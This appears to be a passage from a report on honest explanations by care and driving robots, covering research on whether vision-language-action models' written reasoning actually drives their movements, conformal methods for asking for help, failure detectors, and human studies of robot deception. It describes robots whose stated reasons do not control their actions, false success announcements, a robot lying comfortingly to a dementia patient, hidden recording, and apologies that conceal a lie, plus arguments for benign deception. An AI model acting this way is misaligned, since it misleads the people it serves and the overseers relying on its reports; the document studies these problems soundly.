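A patient can check "Your tablets are on the table" by looking at the table. "I'm going through the living room because a chair is blocking the hallway" is harder to check because he can watch the robot's movement but can't see its reason for moving that way. The Machinery Regulation requires some machines to communicate both their planned movements and the reasons for them. A robot may also express doubt, as in "I'm not sure which box you mean", and its maker then has to show that it does so often enough to prevent most mistakes.

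### Why the written plan may not control the movement

Some vision-language-action models, called reasoning VLAs, write a short plan and then generate movements with the plan added to their input. In one common format, the plan lists all the steps of the task, the steps already done, and the next step. For the care robot, the last line might be "Now I need to pick up the pill box."

If o stands for the camera images and the instruction, z for the text and a for the movement, the model works like this:

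$$\pi(a, z \mid o) = \pi(z \mid o)\;\pi(a \mid z, o)$$

The model draws the text from the first factor and the movement from the second. But the second factor contains o as well as z, so the movement can depend directly on the images. A model whose movement didn't depend on its text at all would still fit the formula.

In ordinary training, each example pairs an image with a sensible text and a sensible movement, so the model can learn to produce both from the image alone. *ARC* (2026) examined attention, the weights that determine how much a network draws on each part of its input. Attention is only a rough guide to influence, but the part of the model that generates movement put most of it on the image and little on the text. Training the same model on text that linked the current situation to the intended effect and the action made it put much more attention on the text.

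### Choosing a movement that fits the plan

A robot can also write a good plan and carry it out badly. In an example from Wu, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Do What You Say*, the model writes that it needs to pick up the soup and then grasps the cream cheese. On familiar tasks, nearly all the written plans were correct, and most failures came from the movements. The researchers' method, SEAL, leaves the model unchanged and adds a check before each step of the plan:

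1. The model writes the next step.
2. It generates up to ten candidate sequences of movements.
3. A simulator predicts the outcome of each sequence.
4. A separate vision-language model, GPT-4o, compares the predicted final image with the written step and answers whether the outcome fulfils it.
5. The robot executes the sequence that fits best. Since the answer is only yes or no, in practice this is the first sequence to pass.

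Wu and colleagues tested SEAL on simulated household tasks, with 50 trials per task. It succeeded in 94 to 97 per cent of trials on familiar tasks. Other tasks combined familiar skills in new ways. For example, a model that had learned to put objects A and B in a basket, and separately to put in object C, had to put in A and C. On these tasks, SEAL outperformed earlier methods by up to 15 per cent. With a different background and camera position, its success rate fell to 45 per cent, still over 17 per cent better than the next best method.

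The predictions in these tests came from copies of the simulator the robot was acting in, so they were unusually accurate. A robot in a real home would need a learned model of how objects behave, and that model might not predict that a jam-covered pill box will stick to a finger.

The checking model can be wrong too, and its errors matter most when good candidates are rare. Suppose it approves 90 per cent of good sequences and 10 per cent of bad ones (the figures are invented). If 30 per cent of the candidates are good, the share of approved sequences that are good is

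$$\frac{0.3 \times 0.9}{0.3 \times 0.9 + 0.7 \times 0.1} \approx 79\%$$

In an unfamiliar room where only 5 per cent of the candidate sequences are good, the share of sequences passing the check that are good falls to about 32 per cent, so the robot would usually execute a bad one.

Wu and colleagues use "faithfulness" to mean that the outcome matches the plan. This is valuable for the care robot, because a patient who hears "I'm going to the kitchen" can rely on it. But it doesn't make the robot's stated reasons true, and if the plan is wrong, SEAL makes the robot better at carrying out the wrong plan. A maker who uses SEAL also has to decide what the robot should do when no candidate passes, which is probably to say that it can't do the step.

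### Five checks on a chain of reasons

In *Do Vision-Language-Action Models Mean What They Say?*, Foutter, Cercola and colleagues (2026) distinguish two properties of a robot's written reasoning. Reasoning is functional if it improves the robot's performance, and faithful if it reflects the process that produced the action. Reasoning can be functional without being faithful, for example when the text helps a robot drive better but doesn't explain why it turned left.

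The researchers first compared two versions of Alpamayo, NVIDIA's openly available driving model, on 200 driving samples. One version had an additional stage of reinforcement learning, in which a model learns from rewards. An annotator judged whether the two versions' explanations differed in substance and whether each explanation fitted the scene. The researchers also measured how far each version's predicted path was from the path driven. The additional training often improved the path even when the explanation stayed the same or got worse. The samples were split into six categories, so some comparisons used few samples, and the researchers call the link between good reasoning and good driving inconclusive.

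They then defined five checks, each testing whether one part of the model's output is consistent with an earlier part or with the camera image. The last column gives the pass rates of a driving model they trained to do well on these checks.

| Check | How the care robot could fail it | Pass rate in driving |
|---|---|---|
| The description fits the camera image | It describes a chair that isn't there | 69.2% |
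| The justification follows from the description | It describes a blocked hallway, then says it is taking a detour because its battery is low | 86.4% |
| The chosen manoeuvre follows from the justification | It says the hallway is blocked, then chooses "go down the hallway" | 97.3% |
| The path carries out the manoeuvre | It chooses "go through the living room", then drives down the hallway | 82.5% |
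| The path carries out the justification | It says it must slow down for the patient, then goes through the living room at full speed | 71.1% |

The fifth check can catch errors that the fourth misses, because the name of a manoeuvre leaves out details such as speed. A piece of reasoning counts as consistent only if it passes all five checks.

To apply the checks at scale, Foutter and colleagues trained a small vision-language model, Pinocchio, as a critic, using 40,000 examples labelled by Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro. On a sample of 100, Gemini's labels matched those of the majority of four human annotators in 87 to 95 per cent of cases, depending on the check. Pinocchio's accuracy was 87 per cent, averaged over consistent and inconsistent examples. The researchers then trained a driving model with rewards for accurate paths and for reasoning that Pinocchio rated as consistent.

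On about 20,000 scenes from Germany, this model's reasoning was consistent 61.4 per cent of the time, compared with 57.5 per cent for a model rewarded for reasoning like an expert's and 43.4 per cent for one rewarded only for accurate paths. The paper reports these differences as 4 and 18 per cent, but they are percentage points. This model's path error was about 4 per cent larger than that of the model rewarded only for accurate paths.

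The researchers also added hazards such as fires and falling cyclists to 66 images. Their model responded appropriately in both its reasoning and its path in only 7.6 per cent of scenes (about five), compared with 4.6 per cent (about three) for Alpamayo 1.5. The paper reports this difference of about two scenes as a "1.6×" improvement.

Gemini labelled Pinocchio's training data, added the hazards to the images and judged the final results. Some of the improvement may therefore come from the model learning what Gemini accepts. Human judges who had no part in the training could test this.

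### Changing the text to see whether the movement follows

Foutter and colleagues acknowledge that consistency is necessary for faithful reasoning but does not prove it. If each part of the text determines the next, and the last part determines the movement, all the parts will agree. But they can also agree when the text has no influence.

Suppose the care robot's training demonstrations all went through the living room, so the robot always takes that route. One evening there is a chair in the hallway. The robot writes that the hallway is blocked, chooses the living room and goes that way. It passes all five checks, but it would have taken the same route even if the chair had not been there.

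To find out whether a robot's stated reasoning is faithful, testers have to intervene by changing one thing and keeping everything else the same. In Foutter and colleagues' example, the tester overwrites "lane keeping" with "turn right" in the car's reasoning. If the reasoning is faithful, the car's path must turn right, even though the camera image suggests driving straight.

A similar test for the care robot could use a simulated bedroom with a free table on each side of the bed. The instruction is "Put the tablets by the bed", and the model writes "I'll put the box on the left table." The testers save the simulation at this point and continue it 100 times with each of four texts. The results might look like this (again, the numbers are invented):

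| Text given to the model | Left table | Right table |
|---|---|---|
| The original, reinserted unchanged | 96 | 4 |
| The original with "left" changed to "right" | 70 | 30 |
| Random words | 93 | 7 |
| No text | 94 | 6 |

Changing the word raises the share of trips to the right table from 4 to 30 per cent:

$$0.30 - 0.04 = 0.26$$

This difference would be close to 1 if the text fully controlled the choice of table, and close to 0 if it had no influence. The last two rows show that the model usually chooses the left table from the image alone. Its original statement therefore predicted well where the box would go, but the text had only a small effect on the choice. The first row is a control, because inserting text by hand could itself disturb the model.

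To test a stated reason, testers have to change the scene. If the robot says it chose the left table because that table is closer, they can move it farther away than the right one. If the robot still goes left and now says the left table has more space, it was probably not choosing by distance.

### What interventions have found

Intervention tests can reverse a ranking of models based on how well their reasoning agrees with their actions. *VLADriveBench* (Nguyen, Guo and colleagues, 2026) tested three driving models. ORION's reasoning agreed best with its actions but had no causal influence on them, whereas Alpamayo 1.5's reasoning had a strong influence despite agreeing less well. A buyer who compared only the text with the driving would have judged ORION's explanations more trustworthy than Alpamayo 1.5's.

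A model's stated reasoning can also influence its movement without describing it correctly. *Measuring the Reasoning-Action Coupling in Driving Vision-Language-Action Models through Counterfactuals* (2026) found that the Alpamayo models responded to changes in the content of their reasoning, but when they stated a move to the left or right, the path did not reliably go that way. ORION and another model, AutoVLA, responded more to the presence or wording of the text than to the driving decision it contained.

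Karnik, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *When Reasoning Helps Action*, corrected mistaken reasoning in two models. In one scene, Alpamayo 1.5 wrote that it should accelerate because the light was green, but the light for its left turn was a yellow arrow. When the researchers substituted the correct reasoning, the car slowed to a stop, and its path error fell from 8.83 to 2.02 metres. They also built a system that detects and corrects doubtful reasoning as the model writes it. In a test of 300 difficult simulated drives, the system reduced the number of drives with a collision from 46 to 32.

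The same approach barely helped DeepThinkVLA, which controls a robot arm. The researchers ran 100 simulated episodes with each kind of text:

| Text given to DeepThinkVLA | Successful episodes |
|---|---|
| Its own reasoning | 86 |
| Correct reasoning | 89 |
| Its own reasoning with the chosen action reversed | 91 |
| Gibberish | 90 |
| No text | 91 |

None of these differences is statistically significant, and the experiment could have missed a true effect of up to about 10 percentage points. Changing the text altered many of the gripper's movements, but not in the direction the text described. In a larger set of episodes, when the model wrote that it would grasp or release something, the gripper moved accordingly in the next ten steps 9.0 per cent of the time, moved the opposite way 14.9 per cent of the time, and hardly moved in the remaining 76.1 per cent. Some of those cases may be harmless,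 because the model can write "grasp the pot" while the arm is still approaching it, but closing the gripper after announcing a release is harder to excuse.

In a different test, the same model's written reasoning strongly affected its success rate. Trinh, Azam and colleagues (2026), in *Altered Thoughts, Altered Actions*, used a scene that allowed ten tasks, so the image did not show which one to do. They corrupted the instruction, for example by changing "turn on the stove" to "turn on the cream cheese box". When they inserted the reasoning the model had written for the correct instruction, its success rate rose by 47.8 percentage points, but it was still 38.0 points below the rate with a correct instruction throughout.

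The two results are compatible. Karnik and colleagues left the instruction intact, so the model could still get the goal from it, whereas in Trinh and colleagues' test only the inserted text contained the goal. Whether a robot follows its written reasoning can therefore depend on what other information it has. Even if the care robot passes an intervention test in which only its written reasoning names the pill box, it may ignore that reasoning when the box is in plain view. The maker has to run these tests in the situations where people will rely on the explanation.

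A robot that fails these tests can still tell people what it is about to do, if its predictions are accurate. It should not give a reason for the action unless an intervention supports that reason.

### Asking for help when more than one option remains

The confidence that a robot's language model reports may have little to do with how often the model is right. Conformal prediction is a statistical method for turning these unreliable scores into a rule with a known error rate. Ren, Dixit and colleagues (2023), in *Robots That Ask For Help*, applied it to robots in a system called KnowNo. In their example, someone tells a robot to put "the bowl" in the microwave when there are two bowls on the counter, one of them metal.

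KnowNo has the language model write four possible next steps, adds "an option not listed here", and records the probability that the model gives to each. Suppose the care robot's maker wants the correct option to survive in at least 90 per cent of requests. The maker collects 99 past requests for which the correct option is known, then proceeds as follows:

1. For each past request, calculate a score of 1 minus the probability that the model gave to the correct option. A high score means that the model found the correct option unlikely.
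2. Sort the 99 scores and take the one at position ⌈(99 + 1) × (1 − 0.1)⌉ = 90, counting from the smallest. The brackets mean "round up". Say this score is 0.82.
3. For each new request, keep every option with a probability of at least 1 − 0.82 = 0.18.
4. If exactly one option remains, carry it out. Otherwise, ask.

One evening the patient says, "Bring me my tablets." The model gives the evening box a probability of 0.52, the morning box 0.31, the painkillers 0.11, the vitamins 0.04 and an unlisted option 0.02. Two options are above 0.18, so the robot asks, "Do you mean the evening box or the morning box?" If he had asked for the evening box by name and the model had given it 0.95, the robot would have fetched it without asking.

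The 90 per cent figure comes from ranking the scores. If the new request is of the same kind as the 99 old ones, its score is equally likely to take any of the 100 places in the combined order. The robot drops the correct option only if the new score is in the top ten, which has a probability of 10 in 100. This holds even if the model's probabilities are inaccurate. A worse model mostly makes the robot ask for help more often. When Ren and colleagues replaced their language model with GPT-3.5, an older OpenAI model, the robot still chose a correct plan 87 per cent of the time but needed help in 86 per cent of cases instead of 67.

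They tested KnowNo on two real robots, with a different target for each:

| | Sorting toy food on a table | Clearing items in an office kitchen |
|---|---|---|
| Target | 75% | 85% |
| Correct plan, with help | 76% | 87% |
| Completed task, with help | 74% | 76% |
| Completed task, without help | 38% | 51% |
| Trials in which the robot asked | 92% | 67% |

In the kitchen, the robot met its target for plans but completed only 76 per cent of the tasks, because it sometimes failed to carry out a correct plan. The guarantee covers the choice of plan. It assumes that the robot can execute the plan and has correctly identified the objects around it, and that the person answers its questions correctly. If a patient with dementia answers "the morning box" in the evening, the robot will bring it.

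The frequent questions are a drawback too. A care robot that asked for clarification on nine trips out of ten would be tiresome, and its patient might start saying yes to everything.

The robot shouldn't report the guarantee as "I'm 90 per cent sure." The 90 per cent is how often the rule keeps the correct option over many requests, not how likely the robot is to be right about this one. Naming the boxes the rule has kept is more honest and useful to the patient.

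### Alarms for a delivery that is going wrong

KnowNo deals with doubt about what to do. A robot also needs to recognise when it is doing the right thing badly, ideally before it drops the tablets. *SAFE* (2025) describes a failure detector for VLAs that produces a failure score at each moment. It uses a probe of the model's activations, like the one that could help explain false success claims. The probe is trained on complete runs labelled only as successes or failures.

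Across four sets of simulated tests, the better version of SAFE scored 78 on tasks absent from its training data, compared with 74 for the best alternative. A score of 78 means that, for a randomly chosen pair of one failed and one successful run, SAFE would give the failed run the higher failure score about 78 per cent of the time, compared with 50 per cent for guessing. SAFE also did well on 13 tasks with a real robot arm. It adds less than a millisecond to each decision, so the care robot could run it continuously.

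An earlier detector, FAIL-Detect, learns only from successful runs and treats large departures from them as warnings. *Can We Detect Failures Without Failure Data?* (2025) reports an average best balanced accuracy of about 76 per cent in simulation. Balanced accuracy is the average of the share of failures detected and the share of successes not flagged, so this figure is not directly comparable with SAFE's. FAIL-Detect suits a maker with few recorded failures. But unfamiliar situations aren't always failures, and when SAFE's developers tried two of FAIL-Detect's best scoring methods on new tasks, the methods scored 66 and 71, both lower than SAFE.

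SAFE uses conformal prediction to decide how high the score must be to trigger an alarm. It calibrates this threshold on successful runs, so the guarantee limits false alarms during successes but not missed failures. *FailureSpot* (2026), a more recent detector, calibrates its threshold the same way.

Take 1,000 deliveries, of which 50 fail, and a limit of 10 per cent on false alarms. The detector may raise up to 95 false alarms in the 950 successful deliveries. If it catches 60 per cent of the failures, an invented figure, it raises 30 correct alarms and misses 20 failures. Only

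$$\frac{30}{30+95} = 24\%$$

of the alarms are then correct. A robot that announced "I've failed" at every alarm would be wrong about three times out of four. It should instead stop and look, and tell the patient about a failure only if it finds one. The 20 missed failures still need the check at the end of the delivery.

Identifying the type of failure is harder than detecting that something is wrong. *Failure Prediction and Classification in Vision-Language-Action Models Via Calibrated Latent Probing* (2026) tested a detector for classifying failures. On a real robot, one version identified the type correctly 57.2 per cent of the time for familiar tasks but only 15.8 per cent for unfamiliar ones, below the 20 per cent expected from guessing. A care robot with such a detector might have good grounds to report that something is going wrong, but not to say what the problem is.

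### How a new home or user breaks the guarantee

The conformal guarantee is an average over situations like those in the calibration set. The average can hide a group of people whom the robot serves badly. If the correct option survives in 94 per cent of requests from most patients, but in only 54 per cent from patients with slurred speech, who make a tenth of the requests, the overall rate is still 90 per cent:

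$$0.9 \times 0.94 + 0.1 \times 0.54 = 0.90$$

A maker can calibrate separately for such groups, but then needs enough cases from each.

The true rate for a particular robot also depends on the calibration sample. With only 99 cases, it will typically differ from 90 per cent by about three percentage points, and an unlucky sample could put it near 84. Ren and colleagues used 400 cases and set a stricter threshold so that they could be 99 per cent confident of reaching their target. Labelling the cases took them 1.5 to 4 hours.

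The argument about ranks fails in a new home, because requests there differ in kind from those used for calibration. Suppose the maker calibrated the robot in flats where each patient had one pill organiser, and the new patient keeps loose packets in a biscuit tin. The model may give the correct option a probability below 0.18 in 30 per cent of requests. The robot would then drop the correct option in those requests, three times as often as the guarantee allows, and the calculation would not show this. The same applies to SAFE's alarms on new tasks, because its developers calibrated the threshold on familiar ones. Its results on new tasks are measurements and carry no guarantee.

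The maker could recalibrate the robot in each home. At ten requests a day, collecting 99 cases would take about ten days, and the robot would have to confirm every request during that time with someone who knows the right answer. The method works with fewer cases, but it becomes very cautious. With nine, the position in the sorted list is ⌈10 × 0.9⌉ = 9, so the threshold depends entirely on the worst case. With eight or fewer, the formula gives a position beyond the end of the list, so the robot has to keep every option and ask every time.

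Even then, ten days of requests from one patient vary less than 99 requests from different people, and they may not include a bad night or a visit from a grandchild. If the doctor changes the prescription, the old cases no longer represent the new requests, so the robot should go back to confirming each request until it has enough new cases.

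## Experiments and surveys on how people understand robots

The patient may still believe he is alone even when the care robot's ear lights turn orange on time and its announcement is accurate. He may be facing the window and miss the signal, or see it and think orange means a low battery. He may also understand the signal and still undress in front of a machine with a friendly face, though he wouldn't in front of a stranger with a camera. Logs and proofs don't show what he noticed or believed, so the maker has to study how people understand the robot.

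Disclosures in paperwork are particularly easy to miss. Rosero, Dula and colleagues (2024), in *Human perceptions of social robot deception behaviors*, describe iRobot's test of new software on Roomba J7 vacuum cleaners in people's homes. The robots took pictures of residents, including young children and people using the toilet. Contractors labelled the pictures for use as training data, and somebody leaked them to social media groups. iRobot confirmed that the residents had accepted user agreements allowing the image collection.

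*RoboLeaks*, by Esposito, Rossi and colleagues, describes the researcher Sætra's distinction between full and partial deception. In full deception, a person believes that the robot is something other than a machine, such as a human or an animal. In partial deception, the person knows that it is a machine but subconsciously responds as if it were not. A questionnaire can detect full deception, but partial deception may show only in people's behavior.

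### Three stories about deceptive robots

Rosero and colleagues asked whether ordinary people regard Danaher's three kinds of robotic deception as deceptive, and whether they approve of them. They recruited 507 people online and kept 498 with usable answers. Each participant read one of three stories:

- **External state:** Maria, who has late-stage Alzheimer's disease, asks her care robot when her husband will be home. He died about three years ago. The robot says he will be home soon.
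- **Hidden state:** Alex rents a holiday house in an area with recent robberies. A robot housekeeper records video while it cleans, and Alex doesn't know.
- **Superficial state:** A robot in a shop helps Anita carry a couch and complains that it will be sore tomorrow, though it has no feelings. Anita tells it to stop and asks a colleague to take its place.

Participants rated their approval from −100 to +100 and the robot's deceptiveness from 0 to 100. They also explained how they would justify the robot's behaviour and said whether anyone else had been deceptive.

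| | Lie to Maria | Hidden recording | Feigned soreness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Participants | 169 | 161 | 166 |
| Average approval | +22.7 | −74.6 | −39.3 |
| Average deceptiveness | 62.4 | 78.3 | 60.4 |
| Answered "yes, deceptive" | 55% | 73% | 55% |
| Wrote that nothing could justify it | 10 people | 58 people | 38 people |
| Saw no deceiver besides the robot | 78.6% | 19.9% | 75.3% |

Participants found the lie to Maria about as deceptive as the feigned complaint of soreness, but on average they approved of the lie and disapproved of the complaint. Across all three stories, the choice of story explained 35 per cent of the variation in approval but only 6 per cent of the variation in perceived deceptiveness. Something other than deceptiveness must have driven much of the disapproval.

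A likely explanation is that the two deceptions benefited different people. For the lie to Maria, 98 participants offered a common justification, such as sparing her feelings or preventing harm. Only 38 did so for the recording, and they mostly mentioned the robberies or checks on the quality of the cleaning. Rosero and colleagues suggest that people may have felt betrayed by the recording because a machine acting as a housekeeper was secretly serving somebody else.

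In the recording story, 111 participants named the owner or manager of the house as deceptive, and only 16 named the robot's programmer or creator. *Will humans accept robots that can lie?* (Brewer Gillham, 2024), a press summary of the paper, however, states that people usually blame third parties "like developers" for unacceptable deceptions. It also states that most participants considered the hidden recording unjustifiable, but in the paper's own counts, only 58 of 161 people (36 per cent) explicitly wrote that. For the care robot, the closest equivalent of the house's owner is the care company or the daughter who installed it. They could be blamed for hidden recording, so they have their own reasons to want a camera lamp that the patient notices.

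People may assign less blame when they think they are dealing with software. Rosero and colleagues cite an experiment in which students received harsh feedback while studying. The students placed less blame on an agent they thought was programmed in advance than on an avatar they thought a person was controlling live. If the effect carries over to robots, a company could escape some blame by letting its remote operators pass as software.

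The survey can't establish that people generally tolerate lies about the outside world more than the other two kinds of deception. Each kind appeared in only one story, and the stories also differed in motive, setting and consequences. The lie to Maria spared her grief, but falsely telling a patient "Your tablets are on the table" could make him miss a dose. Rosero and colleagues recommend writing story templates that can present each kind of deception with only small changes.

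The survey is also weak evidence on whether feigned feelings are deceptive. Danaher mostly denies that they are. Participants were unsure about the robot's soreness no more often than about the other two behaviours, so the public may be less divided than the philosophers. But participants learned from the story that the robot had no feelings, whereas in real life people have to judge that from its behaviour.

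The participants were 37 years old on average and took just under five minutes to finish. When the researchers asked which behaviour they had been judging, only 60 per cent of the recording group named the recording. The participants' disapproval matters to a company that wants public acceptance, but they read about the hidden camera in a story, so their answers can't show whether a patient would notice a lamp.

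### Why a high trust score can be bad news

Experimenters often measure how much people trust a robot, which is a poor substitute for measuring whether they understand it. Rogers, Webber and Howard demonstrated the problem in *Lying About Lying* (2023). In a simulated emergency, 341 people online and 20 in person drove a friend to hospital. A robotic assistant warned of police ahead and advised them to keep to the speed limit. On arrival, the participants learned there had been no police, and the robot gave one of several responses, including apologies with and without an admission that it had lied.

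None of the responses fully restored trust. The most effective was a plain "I'm sorry" that did not admit to the lie, perhaps because it let people assume that the robot had made a mistake. Among the responses that admitted the lie, the most effective was one that explained why the robot had lied. A maker who chose the apology with the highest trust score would therefore build a robot that conceals its lies.

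Apologies also had limited effects in related experiments, though most of these were about errors or broken promises, so they are not replications. *When Robots Say No* (2025) describes a study by Esterwood and Robert in which none of the strategies tested (apologies, denials, promises and explanations) fully restored trust after repeated violations. *WSM-Aware HRI* (2026) reports that denial sometimes does worse than saying nothing, and that trust falls especially sharply when a robot promises to do better and then fails.

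In an experiment that included deliveries, *Impact of Robot Facial-Audio Expressions on Human Robot Trust Dynamics* (2025) measured the same people's trust in a robot at five points, including after a success, a scripted failure and an apology. After one failure, 90 per cent were willing to let the robot try again, compared with 63 per cent after two. The robot's expressions made people feel better about the interaction but only partly restored their belief that it was reliable.

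That partial recovery may be the right outcome, because apologising for dropping a pill box doesn't make a robot any better at carrying one. *The theory of mind and human–robot trust repair* warns that an effective apology can lead people to trust a robot that can't do the task, which creates physical as well as psychological risks. If the care robot drops one box in five, a patient who starts checking the table and gives the robot a lower trust score has understood it correctly.

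Disclosure can also reduce something the designer wants. Ishowo-Oloko and colleagues tested this in *Behavioural Evidence for a Transparency–Efficiency Tradeoff in Human–Machine Cooperation* (2019). Participants played a repeated prisoner's dilemma, a game in which both players do well if they cooperate but each is tempted to exploit the other. They played with either a human or a bot, and the researchers told them, truthfully or falsely, which it was.

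In one experiment, bots were better than humans at getting people to cooperate in a repeated game, but this advantage disappeared when participants knew they were playing with a bot. Playing more rounds with a cooperative bot did not overcome their bias. The bots had no bodies, so the effect of disclosure might be smaller or larger for a home robot. Still, a patient might be less willing to accept a reminder to take his tablets from a robot that discloses it is a machine. The maker should measure any such reluctance and look for honest ways to reduce it, such as having a familiar nurse introduce the robot.

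### Showing how a robot decides

In *Improving Robot Transparency* (2017), Wortham, Theodorou and Bryson built a live display of a robot's decision process and tested whether it helped people with no prior knowledge of the robot understand its behaviour. Some participants watched a video online, while others observed the robot in person. In both settings, those who saw the display understood the robot's behaviour substantially better.

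With the display, better understanding unexpectedly went together with a stronger impression that the robot was "thinking" in one condition. The display did not change how intelligent people judged the robot to be. Accurate information about a mechanism can leave a humanlike impression in place, or perhaps even strengthen it. The care robot's maker could test a simplified display, such as a screen that reads "Looking for the pill box", but a patient with poor eyesight would need to hear the same information aloud.

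RoboLeaks takes almost the opposite approach, with Esposito and colleagues proposing a robot that tells kind lies but reveals them through signs of nervousness. In their planned experiment, a robot helps students play the code-breaking game Mastermind and sometimes praises them however well they play. One version lies calmly. Another widens its eyes, blinks 50 per cent more often, raises its pitch and hesitates for 300 to 500 milliseconds. A third gives accurate feedback. The researchers expect students to trust the nervous version more than the calm one but less than the accurate one.

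The 2025 paper contains a plan and no results, and there are reasons to doubt that its signal would work as disclosure. The paper itself reports that single cues are unreliable signs of lying in humans and that findings about them often fail to replicate. A patient would have to notice a half-second pause and interpret it correctly. The signal is also itself deceptive, because it suggests a nervousness that the robot does not have. A sentence such as "I say that to everyone" would be clearer.

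The systematic review *Deception in HRI and its Implications* (Esposito, Rossi and Rossi, 2025) found only 16 studies of deception by robots that met its criteria. The effects ranged from reduced trust to better engagement and performance. Short experiments can miss changes over time. In one study that RoboLeaks describes, a movement that openly veered towards a false target fooled people only until they got used to it. An accurate light may likewise lose its effect once a patient has seen it every day for a month.

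### Responding to a machine as if it were alive

Berzuk and colleagues argue that knowledge may not protect people from a robot's influence. They cite experiments in which people poured orange juice over a plant at a robot's request, or followed a robot the wrong way during an evacuation. In another experiment, people helped a robot for nearly 30 per cent longer when it used a script matched to their cultural background. People also disclosed intimate information to a robot that had first told them its own "secrets".

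These experiments show that robots can influence people, but not that people hold false beliefs about them. Someone who waters a plant with juice may assume that the experimenter wants it. The robot with secrets comes closer to deception, because it invites people to treat an exchange as mutual when only they have anything to lose.

Berzuk and colleagues compare attachment to robots with attachment to film characters, whom viewers know to be fictional. Defenders of social robots could use the same comparison, since nobody calls a film dishonest for making people cry. Unlike a film, though, a robot can adjust itself to the person it is with and carry a camera into the bedroom. So the care robot's maker should worry more about whether the patient's fondness for it leads him to reveal or permit things he otherwise wouldn't than about the fondness itself.

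*Designing Ethical Social Robots* studied older adults in the field over a longer period, comparing a robot that showed emotions with a control version. People who met the emotional robot saw it as more of a social entity. The researchers had expected this effect to fade over time, but it did not. In interviews, 21 per cent of participants said they found the robot emotionally deceptive, and all of these participants had scored medium or high on attachment to it. Recognising the deception evidently didn't prevent attachment, although people who were more attached may also have been quicker to feel deceived. The researchers deliberately kept the robot's emotional displays mild, so a more expressive robot could have stronger effects.

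Research on chatbots has not supplied the missing design rules. *A Scoping Review of the Ethical Perspectives on Anthropomorphising* (Ferrario, Vinay and colleagues, 2026) examined 22 studies and found little empirical work that connected the effects of humanlike cues to concrete guidance. It also describes a meta-analysis by Klein, which combined experiments on text-based agents and found that such cues have a small positive effect on people's social responses, but the care robot's maker can't use an average of that kind to choose a voice.

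### What is known about people with dementia

Few of these studies included the people a care robot is most likely to mislead. Wang, Perugia and colleagues (2025), in *Social Robots for People Living with Dementia*, searched ten years of research on robots and people with dementia. From 991 records, they selected 26 studies that described how participants perceived and responded to a physical robot.

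Short encounters are less of a problem in this literature. Many sessions lasted 15 to 45 minutes, but researchers often repeated them over weeks or months, and one study ran for nine months. In 21 of the 26 studies, people interacted with the robot without a structured activity.

Wang and colleagues identified three groups of design cues that might contribute to deception and one that might break the illusion. They also found six recurring patterns in how people responded, but concluded that the evidence was insufficient to determine which cues lead to deception.

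Researchers define deception differently, which is part of the difficulty. Sorell and Draper count a robot's design as deceptive only if it leads someone to believe that the robot is a real human or animal. Sharkey and Sharkey consider it deceptive to create the illusion that a robot has mental states. If a woman strokes a robotic cat and tells it about her day, an observer can't tell from her behaviour alone whether she thinks the cat is alive, thinks it is a machine that understands her, or is enjoying a pretence. Wang and colleagues propose separating false beliefs from emotional engagement, which would require researchers to look for evidence of the belief itself.

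They also point out that caregivers and researchers usually decide which deceptions are acceptable, with little direct input from people who have dementia. Rosero's online participants likewise approved the lie to Maria on her behalf.

### The dispute over benign deception

The *Principles of Robotics*, drawn up by a group of British experts in 2010, oppose deceptive designs that exploit vulnerable users and call for a robot's machine nature to be transparent. A lie that comforts Maria isn't obviously exploitation, so it's arguable whether the first requirement forbids it. The second is stricter because it applies even when nobody wants to exploit her.

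Sharkey and Sharkey judge deception by its harmful effects, so they don't condemn every illusion, and they don't accept a designer's good intentions as an excuse. A robot that seems to care could do harm if, for example, a family visited their father less often because he appeared to have company.

The roboticist Ronald Arkin has defended limited uses of deception by robots. In *A Taxonomy of Robot Deception and its Benefits in HRI*, Shim and Arkin reason that robots might provide benefits through deception because humans gain many advantages from it. The taxonomy distinguishes deception that serves the robot from deception that serves someone else. In a later experiment, they had a robot make a gesture of happy surprise to people doing a demanding task, even when those people had answered incorrectly. The gesture was meant to improve their performance and reduce their mental workload.

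Rogers (2024), in *What Happens When a Robot Lies to You?*, adds that people expect socially competent people to know when a lie is appropriate, and that robots which learn from humans may also learn to lie. *Towards Ethical Deception (TED) in HRI* (TED_HRI Workshop, 2026), the page of a robotics conference workshop, calls for deceptive behaviours that respect the autonomy and well-being of older people, patients and children.

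Carli and Najjar (2023), in *Reconsidering Deception in Social Robotics*, doubt that anyone could eliminate deception, because people readily attribute human qualities to objects. This is a good objection to a rule that no patient may ever form a false impression, but a weaker one to restricting what the robot itself claims.

Babel, Saunderson and Rismani (2026), in *Towards A Framework for Levels of Anthropomorphic Deception in Robots and AI*, take this approach. They sort designs by how much humanity a system claims for itself:

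| Level | What the system claims | How the care robot might behave | When Babel and colleagues might allow it |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0: none | No human likeness and no will of its own | It beeps and shows a tablet symbol | Cleaning, delivery and rescue machines without speech |
| 1: transparent | Human likeness, with reminders that it is a machine | "I'm just a robot, but your tablets are due." | Most applications |
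| 2: implicit | Aims of its own, without correcting what people infer | "I believe in you! Keep going!" | Only for a strong reason, such as learning or healthier habits |
| 3: explicit | Feelings, desires or a lasting self | "I will miss you if you die." | Rare emergencies in which a life may depend on it |

The care robot speaks, so it can't be at level 0. DR1 requires it to correct anyone who takes it for a human, but doesn't cover a patient who knows it is a machine and believes it is fond of him. A maker who chose level 1 would add a rule that the robot never claims feelings or wishes. Babel and colleagues acknowledge research that casts doubt on whether such a transparent robot can be an effective tutor or companion. Their framework is a preliminary draft, and they have not shown that different designers would assign the same robot to the same level.

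Now suppose a widower with dementia asks the care robot when his wife will be home. The different views would probably lead to different specifications:

- **Principles of Robotics:** The robot keeps its machine nature plain and tells no comforting lies. It might say, "I'm a care robot. Shall I call your daughter?"
- **Sharkey and Sharkey:** The designer finds out how each possible reply affects people like him, and removes any deceptive reply that does harm.
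- **Arkin:** The robot may tell him a lie for his own benefit. The designer lists the permitted lies and the situations that justify them.
- **Babel and colleagues:** The robot expresses no grief or affection. The framework doesn't decide whether it may lie about the wife, because that lie makes no claim about the robot.

Dementia carers can also distract or redirect a person instead of lying. Wang and colleagues describe a hierarchy by Dresser that puts these responses first and allows outright lies only as a last resort to protect someone from harm. A robot that replies "Tell me about her" asserts nothing false, so it satisfies the no-lying formula. A maker who permits "She'll be home soon" has to add an exception to the formula and then show that the robot lies only in the intended cases.

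Such an exception could easily spread, since the programmer who made the robot announce success after every trip also meant well. Even a maker who accepts Arkin's view should not allow the robot to lie about the camera, the operator or the delivery, because the patient needs those facts to protect his privacy and health.

### A comprehension test for the care robot

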